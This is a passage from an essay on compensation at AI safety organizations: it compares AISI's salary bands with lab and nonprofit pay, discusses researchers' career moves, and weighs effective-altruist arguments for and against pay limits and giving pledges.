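| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets the government pay specialists more without changing the base salary, and at the top level it nearly doubles their pay. The job is also outside the pay framework for other digital specialists in government because it requires unusual expertise. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* describes the allowance as part of staff's ordinary pay, which they can spend as they like. However, it does not count toward the pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level, whereas a contribution on the full £145,000 would be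 about £42,000.

Even with the allowance, AISI's highest salary is 42% below the bottom of the £250,000 to £270,000 range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026), and Anthropic's staff also receive shares. OpenAI's average cost per London employee is about 16 times AISI's highest salary. AISI's top technical salary is 2.2 times its lowest technical salary, a narrower spread than Mondragon's or Ben & Jerry's.

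Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless judge that AISI has brought top technical people into government. They credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models and report that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its testing software. METR, for example, was hiring an engineer in 2026 to run Inspect, AISI's main testing tool. A strict pay limit has not prevented AISI from doing useful technical work.

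AISI can manage this partly because it doesn't build the models it tests. Labs give it access to their models before release, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand this. A lab that paid the same salaries as AISI would have to train its own models with the staff it could attract at that pay.

Besides pay, AISI offers technical staff early access to models from several competing labs, direct contact with the prime minister's office, and freedom from product deadlines. No single lab can give its researchers access to its competitors' unreleased models. Much of what AISI offers would appeal only to people who want to influence AI policy, and Handy and Katz thought that kind of package would draw committed people to a nonprofit.

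The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The federal pay ceiling limits its regular salaries to $197,200, about $88,000 below the bottom of METR's range for technical staff. An American researcher who wants to do safety work outside the labs therefore has a strong financial reason to choose a nonprofit over the government. The British allowance partly addresses this problem, unlike American special rates.

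### Who joins and who leaves

Geoffrey Irving's move from a lab into government is the best documented. He led safety teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before becoming a research director at AISI. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said a main reason was that too few people were working on coordination between AI developers, governments and the public.

When he announced that he was leaving AISI, Irving (2026) wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it was his favorite job so far and that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". This is some evidence for the selection argument, since he was comparing AISI with two labs that paid far more. But AISI was small and new, and such organizations are often full of enthusiasts whatever they pay. Irving was also encouraging people to apply.

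He left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and is starting a nonprofit there. AISI's website also lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Neither departure is evidence that people leave AISI for higher pay at a lab, though a nonprofit in California can pay several times what AISI does.

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up most of the useful technical work, because labs have better access to the newest models. He now thinks he was wrong. He says company safety teams stay within a narrow set of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organizations might find approaches that work. If he is right, a researcher who avoids a careful lab because of its pay limit may do more good at a nonprofit than at the lab, which weakens the displacement argument. But this applies only to researchers who would choose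 a nonprofit over a competitor, and they are probably the most committed.

Other people never join a lab. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026), academics who have watched colleagues leave Stanford and the University of Texas for the companies, worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. They also describe how lab researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, a disadvantage of staying outside that no salary can make up for.

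These accounts come from people who chose to explain themselves in public, and someone who leaves a nonprofit for a lab's shares has less reason to do that than someone who turns down a fortune for a cause. AISI's advertisement lists former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among its technical staff, but doesn't give their number or how many people have gone the other way. The retention figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta don't help either, because they measure how well those companies keep their own staff.

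Working at AISI is also weaker evidence of sacrifice for junior staff than for someone like Irving. A recent graduate may have no offer from a lab, in which case £65,000 and training from well-known researchers is a good job. Some may plan to use that training to get a better job at a lab later. Some of the research on Mondragon's managers suggested that a small employer with strong training can lose people this way. The most useful figure would be the share of AISI's staff who had a lab offer when they accepted, which the institute could collect by asking new recruits.

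### The dispute among effective altruists

Many people in AI safety come from effective altruism, and effective altruists have argued about pay since donations to their organizations grew quickly in the early 2020s. Those who favor moderate pay do not want anyone to struggle financially, but they are concerned about charities that regularly pay more than $150,000, or well above the market rate.

Part of the case for pay limits at small organizations is that lower pay selects for people who care about the cause. A researcher who cares less may choose the most interesting question over the most important one. An operations manager who cares less may hire similar people, and the organization's priorities then drift. One proposal is to pay 80% of the market rate for ordinary jobs and a smaller share for higher-paid ones, so that a job paying $200,000 elsewhere would pay $120,000. Redwood doesn't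 follow that rule, since it advertises a people operations lead job at $200,000 to $250,000.

They also argue that high salaries can discourage the most altruistic candidates. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may assume that somebody just as good would take a very well-paid job if they didn't, and go where they would make more difference. However, a high salary can equally mean that the employer has been unable to fill the job.

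Moderate pay would also let a safety nonprofit survive on donations from people with no stake in any AI lab. A nonprofit with 40 researchers needs $16 million a year to pay them $400,000 each and $6 million to pay them $150,000. Raising the larger sum usually means relying on a few very rich donors, and more and more of the people who can give that much own shares in AI labs, as Anthropic's staff do. A nonprofit that depended on their gifts to match lab salaries would have a reason to go easy on the company whose shares were funding it.

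Charities also bid against each other for the same people, often with money from the same donors. Critics of high pay have suggested that charities agree on a common pay formula, but that would probably be illegal in the United States, for the same reason that labs cannot agree on a pay cap. A funder could limit salaries as a condition of its grants with less legal risk. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that a supplier's cap on the prices its dealers charge is not automatically illegal, and a funder's limit on the salaries its grantees pay is a similar arrangement. Labs have no common funder that could impose such a limit.

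### The case for paying the market rate

*Considerations on Compensation*, a post by a software engineer who donates to AI safety, describes who might join a charity if it paid the market rate. Some people already believe in the cause but have children, or a mortgage near San Francisco taken out while earning a technology salary. Others want to keep some savings in case their plans change. Engineers may also fear that years at a small charity will make it harder to return to the industry, and the post suggests that the resulting loss of future income could be much larger than the pay cut.

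A compensation limit favors people with savings over equally committed people without them. Suppose two researchers care equally about safety, but one has already sold $3 million of lab shares and the other has student debts and two young children. Only the first can comfortably work in London for £145,000. The limit therefore selects for wealth, and in AI much of that wealth comes from earlier work at a lab.

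Higher pay also attracts people who have never heard of the cause. An engineer who reads online that an unknown charity pays as much as Google may look it up and agree with its aims. The post's author would rather choose among too many applicants than have too few committed engineers, but admits that some applicants will only pretend to share the mission. Others add that overpaying a sincere altruist costs little, because that person can donate the surplus or ask for less.

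This reasoning assumes that an employer can tell sincere applicants from insincere ones, which Anthropic's culture interviews suggest is hard. Sincerity also becomes easier to fake as the movement's vocabulary becomes better known. A modest pay discount can therefore still be useful evidence of sincerity, though it is a poor test by itself.

### Generosity and good judgment

Willingness to accept less pay may also measure the wrong trait. Survey research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola separated two traits that make people sympathetic to effective altruism. One is a willingness to give up resources for others, including distant strangers. The other is a preference for the most effective ways of helping, even when a less effective one feels more appealing. The correlation between the two traits was about 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

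Suppose the relationship is linear and a low salary attracts people who are one standard deviation more generous than average. Their preference for effectiveness would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average. A lab needs people who will correctly judge which risk matters most and say so when it is inconvenient. These qualities probably have more in common with the preference for effectiveness than with generosity, so a low salary would mostly select for the less relevant trait.

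A correlation of 0.24 is fairly large by the standards of personality research. It may overstate or understate how closely the two traits are related, because the researchers chose their survey questions partly for how well the answers predicted interest in effective altruism. With a different measure of concern for strangers, the correlation with the preference for effectiveness was 0.39. Even at that level, many generous people would have poor judgment, and many careful thinkers would not take a pay cut.

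### Promising to give up the excess

A person can accept a lab's full pay and take the Further Pledge, a promise to live on a fixed sum and give away everything above it. Some effective altruists suggested that everyone working for effective altruist organizations should take the pledge, but the idea did not catch on.

A promise like this could do some of what a pay limit is meant to do, with less displacement. Candidate B in the earlier table has an outside offer of $3 million and values the lab's mission at $2.5 million a year, so B turned down a $400,000 job that was worth $2.9 million to B in total. Suppose the lab instead pays $3 million but requires staff to donate everything above $400,000 to causes they choose. If B values each donated dollar at 10 cents, the $2.6 million donation raises the job's total value to $3.16 million, and B joins. Candidate C, who has the same outside offer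 but values the mission at only $100,000, still declines. The lab saves no money, and it would still need to test ability to keep out people like candidate D, who has few other options.

The form of the promise also affects what staff stand to lose from a safety delay. Someone who pledges a percentage, as Anthropic's founders did, still bears part of any loss. But if an employee with $10 million in shares promised to keep no more than $2 million, and a delay cut the share price by a tenth, the employee would lose nothing and the charities would bear the whole $1 million loss.

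A fixed sum removes an employee's selfish reason to resist a delay, but not the charitable one. An employee who plans to fund safety research with the other $8 million might push for a release because the money would do so much good, and could feel principled in doing so. Giving the shares early to a fund that sells them immediately would remove that reason too, since later price changes would no longer affect the gift.
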